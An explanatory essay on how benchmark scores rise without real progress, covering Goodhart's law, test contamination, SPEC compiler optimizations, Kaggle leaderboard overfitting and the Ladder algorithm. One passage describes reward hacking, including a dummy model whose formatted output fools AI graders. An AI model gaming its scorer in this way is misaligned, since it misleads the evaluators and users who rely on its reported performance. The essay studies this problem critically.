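# Benchmarks as proxies: how a leaderboard score can rise without progress on the underlying problem

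## What a benchmark stands in for, and how a score can rise without progress

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The tasks might be exam questions, photographs to label or faults in a computer program to repair. The scorer, which turns a system's output into a score, can be a program, another AI model or a person. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. People use similar measures in other fields to compare things that are hard to compare. For example, governments judge schools by exam results, and magazines rank universities.

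A benchmark is a proxy, something people measure in place of the ability, quality or understanding they want to know about, which is the underlying problem. A company choosing a coding assistant, for example, wants to know whether it programs well, but cannot try it on every program its staff will ever need. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that people use benchmarks because such exhaustive testing is impossible, and that a set of examples lets them predict how a system will do in use if the examples resemble those conditions closely enough. A score also leaves less room for a judge's impressions than a conversation with the system does, and it gives developers something definite to improve.

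ImageNet is a collection of photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s. In its best-known test, a program must put each photograph into one of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Few applications need exactly those categories. Nguyen points out that researchers prized a high score because they took it as evidence that a system could handle images in general. That conclusion depends on two inferences. The first is that the program will perform similarly on other photographs of the same sort, which is a matter of ordinary statistics and becomes safer with more test photographs. The second is that a program that sorts photographs well can see in general. This is a claim about what the test measures, so adding more photographs can't establish it.

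The wider claim needs what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. The "construct" is something like intelligence or reading ability, which nobody can observe directly. To argue for construct validity, a tester shows that scores agree with other measures of the same ability, differ from measures of other abilities, and predict what people do outside the test. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, complains that few AI benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. Fodor cites interviews with 19 analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to choose or build language models, most of whom doubted that the scores had much to do with their real tasks. Some of Fodor's verdicts on what models cannot do now look wrong, but the complaint about missing evidence does not depend on them.

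*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known criticism of general claims based on narrow tests. Its title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street puppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Raji and colleagues compare that museum to benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE, a bundle of nine tests of English that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers treated progress on these two benchmarks as progress toward general vision and general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that nobody has defined the full range of tasks that the benchmarks are supposed to sample. The tasks were often chosen because the data were available, and were described as general only afterwards.

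This seems right as a criticism of the word, but it applies less to the tests. Validity comes in degrees, and a system that does well on nine language tasks will probably do better than a weak one on a tenth. How well results on some tasks predict results on others has to be checked case by case, and it can change over time.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A measure can work for years and then stop working, as the economist Charles Goodhart saw at the Bank of England. Around 1970 the Bank's economists estimated how much money the public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. If the relation was as stable as it looked, the authorities could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and in 1971 they moved to drop their direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down, with money growing far faster than incomes and interest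 rates implied. Goodhart put much of this down to the policy change itself, because banks that were free to compete offered much better interest on some deposits, which gave customers a new reason to hold them.

The remark that became Goodhart's law was a half-joking aside from those years. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) reprints the paper on the British experience that came out of that period. The original remark, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that any "observed statistical regularity" (a relation found in past data) "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) kept that wording three decades later when discussing the European Central Bank. Most people know the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it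 ceases to be a good measure". Her version is blunter, because it drops "tend to", and it suggests that somebody must be chasing the target. In the British case, though, the old relation failed because it had depended on how people behaved, and they behaved differently under new rules. Nobody cheated, and the banks were not trying to raise or lower any statistic.

The psychologist Donald Campbell predicted that relying on an indicator for decisions would encourage cheating and harm the work being measured. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

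Police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that a force solves, were an example of both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could decline to record a complaint until they had solved it. They could also bargain with burglars caught in the act, who might get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries. According to the research Campbell drew on, the burglars had probably not committed some of them. The confessions improved the statistics, and burglars who confessed to more crimes got lighter punishments.

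Another of Campbell's cases came from schools in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the gains in test scores. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that one test, which they had done. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value when the scores become the aim. He conceded that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal. More evidence has appeared in the half century since, but the anecdotes already show the need to check whether a higher score reflects greater general competence.

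### From a useful score to a misleading one

Applied to benchmarks, the two laws give the following argument. Under ordinary conditions, a score tracks the underlying problem. But when developers are rewarded for the score, and some ways of raising it take less effort than improving the system, they use those ways and the link between score and quality weakens. Each step depends on conditions that may not hold in a given case, though people often repeat the argument as if it were a law of nature.

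A score can track the underlying problem only if the test has some construct validity among systems that nobody has tuned to it. If the test never had any, its scores were uninformative about the problem from the start, and the fault lies with the test's designer.

Rewards matter only if somebody acts on the number and developers know it. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census but not the vote totals, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, whereas politicians had until recently made no use of the census figures. For the same reason, an obscure benchmark with a sloppy scorer may be more trustworthy than a famous one with a careful scorer.

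Gaming means raising a score or rank by means that do not improve the underlying ability in proportion, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. It is worthwhile only when a point gained that way costs less than a point gained honestly. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes a formal version of this for statistical models that predict something about people from their recorded characteristics, when those people can later alter the characteristics at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, a person alters each characteristic in proportion to the weight the model gives it. The model then multiplies the alteration by the same weight, so the distortion grows with the square of the weight. Doubling the weight on one characteristic therefore quadruples its contribution to the error. If the cost of alteration is high enough, the error nearly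 vanishes. Leaderboards are a different setting, but the dependence on cost surely carries over, and models of developers as players in a game start from the same comparison of costs.

Gaming a benchmark makes its ranking wrong only if some developers gain more from it than others. If every developer gained 18 points, the scores would all be 18 points too high, but the order would be correct. Readers could still use the scores to choose the best system, though they would overestimate each system's ability.

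A simple equation keeps these quantities apart:

score = quality + test-specific gain + noise

Quality is ability on the underlying problem, measured in test points. Test-specific gain is whatever raises the score on this test and nothing else. Noise is luck, such as which items the test happens to contain. Suppose, leaving noise aside for now, that two developers each start with a system of quality 50 and have 10 units of effort to use. Each unit of real work adds 1 point to quality and therefore to the score, while each unit of gaming adds 3 points to the score alone.

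| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Units of real work | 10 | 4 |
| Units of gaming | 0 | 6 |
| Quality at the end | 60 | 54 |
| Score at the end | 60 | 72 |

Developer B ranks first with the worse system. The top leaderboard score has risen 22 points, from 50 to 72, while the best system anyone can buy has improved by 10. A customer who trusts the ranking and buys from B gets an improvement of 4. If A notices and copies B's division of effort, the two tie, the scores stay high, and the best available quality drops from 60 to 54, which is Campbell's second kind of damage, the damage to the work.

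The example depends on gaming adding 3 points per unit. At 1 point per unit, gaming would gain B nothing, and below that B would lose the lead. Even B's system improved, so scores can still reflect some progress under pressure. Nguyen stresses that turning performance into an explicit target lets developers compare methods, keep what works and discard the rest, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks drove the field forward despite their faults. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, is part of a line of work that tries to state formally when optimizing a proxy still serves the intended goal and when it does harm. In the table, gaming only wastes effort, but it can also do damage. Fodor cites an experiment in which training language models on material from some benchmarks lowered their scores on others.

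### Where false gains come from

Manheim and Garrabrant count at least four mechanisms under the name "Goodhart's law." It helps to sort false gains on benchmarks by how they arise, because a check that catches one kind will often miss another.

A developer can raise a score without any bad intent by picking the best of several noisy results. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a system, all equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer reports the best of the twenty scores, the expected gain is about 3.7 points, though the system is no better. That expected gain disappears when the developer reruns the chosen version on fresh items.

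The way a benchmark is built can also make scores rise without progress. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, an essay by shash42, describes the common habit of testing a leading model on a pool of questions and keeping only those it gets wrong. Suppose the model answers 70% correctly. The published benchmark consists of the other 30%, so the model's score on it is zero. If each answer were an independent draw with a 70% chance of being correct, the same model would score about 70% on the published set when run again, and so would an equally good new model. In practice the remaining questions are somewhat harder, so the effect is smaller, but part of the rapid early rise on such a benchmark is due to chance rather than better models.

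A score can also rise without progress because a model has already seen the test. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions also appear. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The usual defence is a held-out test set, whose answers the organisers keep from developers. Fodor reports that GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, correctly answered 65% of the physics questions in a fixed, public set from a science benchmark and 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor takes the gap as a sign of how extensive contamination was. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but so may a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

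Developers can also tune a system to the peculiarities of a test even if the system has never seen the test's questions. Multiple-choice questions are easy to exploit this way because test writers often invent the wrong answers, which can make the real one stand out. According to shash42, it is possible to get at least half of MMMU Pro right without the images its questions are about. Sometimes a model learns such shortcuts without anyone intending it. Nguyen mentions image classifiers that recognised cows on grass much more readily than cows on a beach, because they had learned the pasture along with the animal. Testers have to change the format or the setting to expose these shortcuts, since new questions of the same kind will have the same giveaways and new pictures of cows will have the same grass.

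Fodor notes that practice and coaching on the components of an IQ test raise people's scores but make the test a poorer predictor of how they do on other tasks. This is close to direct evidence that the link between score and ability has weakened. Fodor expects a larger effect in language models, because a developer can tailor a model's design, data and training to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a pupil.

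Finally, a developer or a model can exploit the scorer, even with output that doesn't answer the question. In one experiment that Fodor describes, researchers built a dummy model that gave the same reply to every instruction, formatted to confuse the AI models grading it. It fooled even strong graders such as GPT-4 about 80% of the time. When a trained model gets a high score without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. Writing new questions doesn't prevent tricks that work regardless of the question, so somebody has to read the outputs.

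A score can also be fully earned and the inference from it still wrong, because the proxy was too narrow. PostTrainBench tests agents, meaning AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Each agent gets ten hours, one graphics processor and web access to train a small language model to do better on a given task. People read the results as a measure of progress toward AI that improves itself. But shash42 argues that with so little computing power, the promising strategy is to find worked solutions from a much stronger model online and train the small model to imitate them. The two best agents at the time of writing did this in most of their runs.

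The small models really do improve, so the gain is not false in the sense of the equation. But the agents show skill at finding and copying a better teacher, and a laboratory that already has the strongest model has no better teacher to copy. shash42 classes this as a shortcut. One could equally say that the agents did the task they were given, and that other people mistook it for a different task. The distinction matters in practice because closing a loophole in the scorer would change nothing here.

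### Rankings and the choice of weights

Whoever builds a leaderboard that combines several measures must also decide how much each one counts. The magazine US News & World Report, for example, ranks American universities by a weighted sum of measures such as reputation, graduation rates, spending and class size. Columbia University climbed from 18th place in 1988 to second in 2021. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a professor of mathematics at Columbia, published an analysis of the figures behind that position. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used the university's course directory to estimate the share at between about 63% and 67%. US News withdrew Columbia's ranking that summer and placed it 18th in September. The university acknowledged errors and revised its figure for small classes to 57%.

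Columbia fell sixteen places in a year, but nobody supposes its teaching got that much worse. Part of its earlier rank came from incorrect data, whether or not the errors were deliberate. How far those errors could move the rank depended on the weights, which the magazine chose. Class size, for example, counted for 8% of the total because the editors decided it should. Even with correct data, the rank would have depended on such choices. If one university scores 90 for teaching and 60 for research, and another scores 70 and 85, the second wins by 77.5 to 75 when the weights are equal. If teaching counts for 60% and research for 40%, the first wins by 78 to 76, though neither university has changed.

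AI leaderboards have the same feature in a less visible form, because most of them take a plain average, which gives every included task equal weight and every omitted task zero weight. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of tasks matters on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. They recomputed the ranking of some 55 models for different selections of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first. Nearly 60 of the 70 selections gave different orders for the top three places, and the same was true for the top five.

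The experiment undermines the claim that the model in first place is simply the best one, but it does not show that rankings are arbitrary. About 49 of the 55 models never came first on any selection of four tasks. Many of the models were also variants of a single design, the transformer, so close contests at the top were to be expected. Dehghani and colleagues add that some fields, such as recommender systems, have no agreed set of tests, so researchers can choose the ones that suit their method. That makes the choice of weights another way to game a benchmark. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) starts from the same fragility and looks for small sets of tasks that reproduce the ranking from a large set. Using a small set requires less testing, but if it reproduces the ranking, it also reproduces whatever was questionable in the original selection.

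Even a benchmark with a single kind of task is weighted by its mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose 90 questions out of 100 are easy. One model answers 96% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 87.4. A second model answers 92% and 40%, for a total of 86.8, and ranks lower. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the second model would lead by 66 to 53. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. If s(z) is a model's success rate on questions of difficulty z, its benchmark score is the average of s(z) over the difficulties of the test's questions. They measure how far the test's mix is from a target mix by the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale, from 0 to 1, to turn one mix into the other. If the gap between two models changes only gradually with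 difficulty, a small distance guarantees that a clear lead on the target mix remains a lead on the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks from which ones a range of models got right and wrong. They compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty and found ten at a distance of 0.10 or more from it. The average scores on those ten give more weight to some levels of difficulty than others, which few readers of a leaderboard will know. This does not make the benchmarks wrong, since Sun and colleagues describe an even spread as only a default for people with no particular use in mind.

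Sun and colleagues also found wide ranges of difficulty with no questions in them, which cause the opposite error: a model can improve a great deal within such a range while its score stays the same. They prove that, in the worst case, no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. They propose rewriting existing questions to fall within these gaps. Adding three questions per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

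## Processor speed tests and the compilers tuned to them

Computer makers tuned their products to benchmarks long before anyone ranked language models. Their gains are easier to check than most, because anyone with the same machine can time the same programs again. In the 1980s the makers advertised speed in millions of instructions per second, which was a poor way to compare different designs because one machine's instruction might do the work of several on another. In October 1988 Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to agree on a better measure. *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, by Kaivalya Dixit of IBM, describes SPEC as a nonprofit consortium of 22 computer vendors, including IBM. Server buyers still use its processor tests, and SPEC (2026) released the latest version in May 2026.

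### How a SPEC score is computed

SPEC's processor tests are mostly real programs that do heavy computation, such as a circuit simulator. SPEC distributes them as source code, which a compiler must translate into the processor's own instructions before the processor can run it. A program has many correct translations, but some run much faster than others, because a compiler can reorder steps or calculate unchanging results in advance. A SPEC score therefore reflects the processor, the memory and the compiler together. Testers choose the compiler, and some chip makers write their own.

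For each program, SPEC divides the time on a fixed reference machine by the time on the machine under test:

ratio = reference time / tested time

The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios, which for ten programs is the tenth root of their product. In 1989 the reference machine was a VAX-11/780, so a ratio of 50 meant that a program ran 50 times as fast as it did on the VAX. Dixit lists reasons for choosing the geometric mean, including that it gives every program the same weight and that swings on one program have relatively little effect.

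Suppose a machine has a ratio of 80 on each of ten programs, and a new compiler raises one of them to 730. The ordinary average would rise from 80 to 145, and the geometric mean from 80 to about 100. The geometric mean limits the effect of the outlier, but it still rises by about 25% when nine of the ten programs run no faster than before. In general, making one of n programs k times faster multiplies the geometric mean by the nth root of k.

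### matrix300

Something similar happened to SPEC's first suite, SPEC89. One of its ten programs, matrix300, only multiplied 300-by-300 matrices (tables of numbers). *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to a textbook on computer design, reports that the program spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. SPEC had included it to exercise the memory system.

A processor keeps recently used numbers in a cache, a small and fast memory, and waits much longer for data it must fetch from main memory. A 300 by 300 table of eight-byte numbers takes up 720,000 bytes, but the IBM workstation in the textbook's example had a data cache of about 64,000 bytes. To compute one entry in the product of two such tables, the program reads a row of the first and a column of the second. By the time it needs the same number again, other numbers have often pushed it out of the cache, so the processor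 has to fetch it from main memory again.

Compilers began to avoid most of these fetches through blocking, a technique that reorders the calculation so that the program works on small square tiles. Three tiles of 50 by 50 numbers, one from each input table and one for the result, take up 60,000 bytes and fit in that cache together. The processor can then use each input number 50 times before moving on. The program still does all the multiplications, but it rarely waits for memory, the delay SPEC had wanted to test.

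With the improved compiler, the IBM machine ran matrix300 729.8 times as fast as the VAX, more than nine times the ratio with the standard compiler. The VAX took 4,525 seconds, so the IBM machine's running time fell from about a minute to 6.2 seconds. A second program that did matrix calculations also ran faster, and the testers used special compiler settings for these two alone. The other eight programs ran no faster than before. On every program except matrix300, the IBM machine was between about 30 and 140 times as fast as the VAX.

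By the rule above, a ninefold gain on one of ten programs raises the overall score by about 25%. The same gain raised SPEC's separate score for floating-point work (calculation with fractional numbers) by about 44%, because that score combined only six programs.

SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in January 1992. Brian Case gives several reasons in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*. On some machines the program now finished in under six seconds, and its input numbers were written into the program itself, so an aggressive compiler could do most of the computation before the timed run. The programs in the new suite read their input from disk instead.

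Dixit lists scores on both suites for many machines. These are the floating-point scores for four of them:

| Machine | 1989 suite | 1992 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 6000/560 | 143.6 | 85.5 | −40% |
| IBM 6000/340 | 88.7 | 51.9 | −41% |
| SGI Crimson | 77.8 | 61.5 | −21% |
| SPARCstation 2 | 27.4 | 22.7 | −17% |

A buyer comparing the IBM 340 with the SGI Crimson would have picked a different machine depending on the suite. Removing matrix300 probably explains most of IBM's fall, although most of the new suite's 14 programs were also new. Dixit gives the workstation from the textbook's example a floating-point score of 123 on the old suite. If that score includes the 729.8, the other five programs average only about 86, which is 30% lower than the full score.

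### How much of the jump was progress

People who knew the benchmark well did not regard the matrix300 scores as fraud. Some critics considered it cheating to speed up a benchmark through software, but Dixit disagreed because users experience the whole system, including the compiler. Case called blocking an important compiler improvement, useful in many settings, and objected only that matrix300 had too much weight in the score. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, distinguishes compiler writers' "frenzied efforts to crack" benchmarks from "natural improvements in compilers", and counts matrix300 among the benchmarks that natural improvements spoiled. According to the textbook, however, several companies bought or developed the technology because the program spent so much of its time on one line. Both accounts can be true, since a company may pay for a useful technique to raise its score.

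Whatever the motive, a customer's gain depended on their workload. If a customer spends a tenth of their computing time multiplying large matrices, the same share that matrix300 had among the ten programs, making that work nine times faster cuts the total time by 8.9%. The machine then gets through the whole workload about 10% faster, rather than the 25% suggested by the score. A customer would have to spend about 22% of their time on such work to gain the full 25%, and one who only compiles C programs would gain nothing.

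The ninefold speed-up was real, and for a physicist who multiplied matrices all day it was worth more than the overall score suggested, but for most buyers it was largely test-specific gain. How much of a score reflects quality and how much is test-specific gain depends on whose work the test represents.

### The marking of Intel results in 2024

By early February 2024, SPEC had added a note to many published results that relied on 523.xalancbmk, a program in its 2017 suites that converts XML documents into web pages and other text. The full ruling appears with a result for an xFusion server with two Intel Xeon processors, first published in April 2023 (SPEC, 2023). SPEC found that Intel's compiler sped up 523.xalancbmk "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset", in a way that had "narrow applicability" elsewhere. SPEC would publish no more results that used the optimization,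 but it left the old ones up "for historical reference" with their scores unchanged. The word "invalidates" in TechRadar's title, *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, is therefore stronger than the ruling supports.

SPEC's website confirms the ruling on the pages for individual results, but the totals come from journalists. ServeTheHome, a server review site, published the first count, over 2,000, in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) and raised it to over 2,500 the next day. TechRadar and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* both put the total above 2,600. In a statement to TechRadar, Intel neither admitted nor disputed the finding, saying that it respected the decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance".

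TechRadar also cites an estimate from the website Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by about 9% when a machine runs one copy of each program, and by about 4% when it runs many at once. Since each score combines ten programs, a 4% rise overall requires xalancbmk alone to run about 48% faster, and a 9% rise requires it to run about 2.4 times as fast. The xFusion server, which ran 64 copies, had a ratio of 449 on xalancbmk and an overall score of 282. If the 4% estimate holds for that server, the figures without the optimization would have been about 303 and 271.

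Later versions of Intel's compiler lacked the optimization, so its effect can be roughly checked. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a marked result with one for a newer Intel chip that had nearly the same design, a higher clock speed and the newer compiler. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on the other, xalancbmk. The two servers came from different makers, but it is hard to think of a hardware difference that would slow only that program.

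The gain also distorted rankings because it was uneven. ServeTheHome saw no AMD processors among the marked results, presumably because few companies use Intel's compiler for a rival's chips. Comparisons between two Intel servers with the same compiler were probably still sound, but comparisons between Intel and AMD favored Intel by a few percent.

### The wider-class rule

The ruling applied a long-standing SPEC rule. In the rules for the 2017 suites, SPEC (2020) required that an optimization improve performance for "a class of programs larger than" the suites themselves and produce correct code for such a class. The vendor also had to recommend the optimization to customers and support it. SPEC conceded that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between a legitimate optimization that happens to help a benchmark and one that helps nothing else.

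The rules for the 2026 suites are more precise. SPEC now bans "benchmark specials", methods so narrowly tuned to one of its programs that they do not reasonably apply to other people's real code. A method counts as a special if the benchmark's name or file path triggers it, if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A vendor can clear a method by showing that it speeds up at least one section of an independent, real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and off. If a method meets both the criteria for a special and the speedup test, or neither, the decision depends on less definite signs, such as whether the conditions that trigger the method would ever occur in a real program.

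Blocking would pass easily, since it speeds up matrix programs unrelated to SPEC. Intel's optimization, as SPEC described it, looks like a clear case of using information taken from the benchmark.

SPEC employs no independent auditor and states that it assumes testers are honest. It relies mainly on its members, who compete with one another, to check results. A committee reviews results before they go on SPEC's website. Vendors may publish elsewhere without review, but any member can then request the raw files. The tester must supply them within ten working days, and they become public. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000 and turns out to have used 50 chips. A rival that scored 999 with 25 chips is free to advertise the difference. SPEC can also demand a new run or require a vendor to make an optimization more general.

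Rivals have the expertise and motive to look hard, which is probably why SPEC caught the xalancbmk optimization at all. But the xFusion result stood for more than nine months before SPEC added the note, and ServeTheHome points out that Intel had already removed the optimization from its compiler by then. Anyone who bought a server in 2023 because of those scores had no warning.

### What the rule can and cannot separate

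As a general criterion for telling gaming from progress, the wider-class rule does not require anyone to prove intent, because people can test whether an improvement works elsewhere. But the rule sets only a minimum and does not measure how much of a gain carries over. An optimization that makes a benchmark program 50% faster and part of one other program 2% faster can pass the numerical test, and the score will still reflect the full 50%. The matrix300 benchmark shows how misleading a fully legitimate gain can be. To judge how much of a rise is progress, a reader also needs the average gain on a sample of programs outside the suite.

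The same pattern has already appeared in the 2026 suites. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* ran them on three machines, first compiled with version 20 of LLVM, a widely used compiler, and then with version 22. Most of the integer programs ran at nearly the same speed. But sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data, became 63% faster on an Intel machine, 90% faster on an AMD one and 129% faster on an Nvidia one. Each suite has at most 14 programs, so a 129% gain on one raises the overall score by about 6%, which is nearly all of the rise on the Nvidia machine. ServeTheHome could not identify the cause, and nothing in the results suggests a breach of the rules. If the change also speeds up other encryption software, it is progress for people who run that software, but the overall score will still overstate the gain for everyone else.

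SPEC's numerical test also requires switching an optimization off and timing the program again, which compiler writers can usually do. Language model developers cannot easily remove the effect of one batch of training data from a finished model, and training a second model without that data may cost too much. A wider-class rule for AI benchmarks would therefore usually have to compare a model's results on the benchmark with its results on fresh tasks of the same kind.

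## Machine-learning competitions with a hidden test set

The usual way to evaluate a program that learns from examples is to test it on new ones. The organizer of a competition gives developers a training set of examples with their correct answers, called labels. A program can memorize those, so the organizer ranks the programs by their accuracy on a held-out test set from the same source.

A hidden test set gives reliable scores on the condition that developers settle on all their programs before seeing any of the scores. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes/no questions. If a developer submits one finished program, luck typically moves its score by less than a percentage point. If 400 programs chosen this way take the test, a standard inequality gives a 95% probability that every score lies within 3.5 points of the program's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar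 questions.

On Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010, competitors submit their program's answers, see a score, change the program and submit again. After many rounds the program depends partly on the hidden labels, and its score may overstate its accuracy. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set. To guard against it, Kaggle splits the hidden labels at random into two parts. One part produces the public leaderboard during the competition. The other produces a private leaderboard, which Kaggle reveals at the end and uses to pick the winners.

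### What each score gives away

A competitor can learn hidden labels from the score, even though it is a single number covering thousands of them. If they change one answer and resubmit, the new score shows whether the change was right. At one label per submission, someone who started from pure guesses could learn roughly 400 of the 4,000 labels in 400 tries. Guessing the rest would bring their score to 55%.

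Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets more out of the same number of tries. The competitor submits k lists of answers chosen by coin toss. On n questions a list gets half right on average, but usually lands a little above or below. The average distance from half is about 0.4/√n as a share of the questions, or 0.63 percentage points when n is 4,000. Whenever a list scores below half, the competitor reverses every answer in it, so that 49.4% becomes 50.6%. Each answer in each list is now right with a probability slightly better than chance:

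1/2 + 0.4/√n

The competitor then takes a majority vote of the k lists on every question. On average the correct answer leads the wrong one by 0.8k/√n votes, while chance moves that lead up or down by about √k votes. The ratio between the two is 0.8√(k/n). As long as this ratio is small, the bell curve gives the expected accuracy of the majority as

1/2 + 0.32√(k/n)

With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, the correct answer leads by about 5 votes on average, and the lead varies by about 20 votes by chance. The majority answer is then right on roughly 60% of the questions, although the competitor has never looked at any of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions, but they don't work out the constant, 0.32. In their version, the competitor discards the lists that score below half instead of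 reversing their answers, which wastes some information.

| Use of 400 submissions on 4,000 yes/no questions | Expected public score |
|---|---|
| Submit the best of 400 random lists | 52.3% |
| Change one answer at a time | 55% |
| Majority vote of the lists that score above half | 57% |
| Majority vote after reversing the lists that score below half | 60% |

In the equation score = quality + test-specific gain + noise, quality stays at 50. The private leaderboard exposes the trick, because the same answers still match about half of the private labels.

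Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores it returns. The limit slows the attack, but the rounding is too fine to affect it. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, and the attack still works when they are off by about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

Hardt also simulated the attack on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle competition with a prize pool of $3 million. The simulated competitor climbed from around 150th place on the public leaderboard to 6th within about 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one real team had made. Hardt didn't have the true labels and had to model them, so the exact ranks mean little. The public ranks also did not decide who won the prize money, though a high public rank still has some value, for instance on a job application.

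### How the Ladder limits the leak

The attack depends on learning whether each bad submission was slightly better or slightly worse than chance. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, withholds that information. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Before the first submission, set the best error so far to infinity.
2. When a submission arrives, compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
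3. If that rate is below the best so far by more than a fixed step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step, report it and record it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and a team's best reported error is 20%. If the team's next submission has an error of 19.6%, or even 35%, the reported error stays at 20%. If it has an error of 18.7%, the reported error drops to 19%, and the submission after that needs an error below 18% to lower the reported error again.

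Under this rule, submitting random lists soon stops producing useful replies. Even with no required margin, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record on average, and the competitor doesn't learn whether each of the others scored above or below half.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the error the Ladder reports stays close to the true error of the team's best submission so far. The largest discrepancy is of the order of

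(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard the attack produces a discrepancy of order √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. The Ladder's guarantee holds without a limit on submissions or any assumption about how competitors choose them, provided that the test questions are independent draws from the population of interest and the loss on each question is bounded. The simplest version also requires each competitor to use only one account. The guarantee covers only the best submission to date, so a team learns nothing reliable about submissions that fail to improve on it.

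The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's full inequality limits the discrepancy to about 21 percentage points with 95% probability, which is twice the distortion the attack achieves on an ordinary leaderboard. The limit rises to only about 26 points at a million submissions, so the theorem is more useful for showing how slowly the error grows than how large it is. Halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many questions. A randomized version in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reduced this to between five and six times.

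The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated competition with 4,000 public labels, using a variant of the Ladder that adjusts its own step. The reported score strayed no further than one would expect from the best-scoring of k random lists. They then reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, using 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. The Ladder did no harm there, but it had little to correct because hardly any overfitting had occurred. They also concede that the rule for adjusting the step is a heuristic, so their proofs are for a slightly different version from the one they tested.

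The Ladder algorithm is vulnerable to competitors who use multiple accounts. As one defense, *The Ladder* suggests running the algorithm for each rank on the leaderboard instead of for each team. For the ordinary version, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a competitor had 30 accounts, the organizer would need about 30 times as much test data.

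### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

The figure of 30 accounts comes from a real case involving the ImageNet challenge, which counted a picture as wrong if its label was not among a program's five best guesses. By 2015 several companies were competing for the lowest error, and developers could submit to the organizers' test server twice a week. In May that year the Chinese internet company Baidu reported an error of 4.58%. AIwire (2015) gives errors of 4.8% for Google, 4.94% for Microsoft and 5.1% for humans.

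In a statement on the ImageNet website (2015), the organizers reported that, according to the server's records, a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. The submission limit would have allowed fewer than 50 in that period. The team made more than 40 in five days in March alone.

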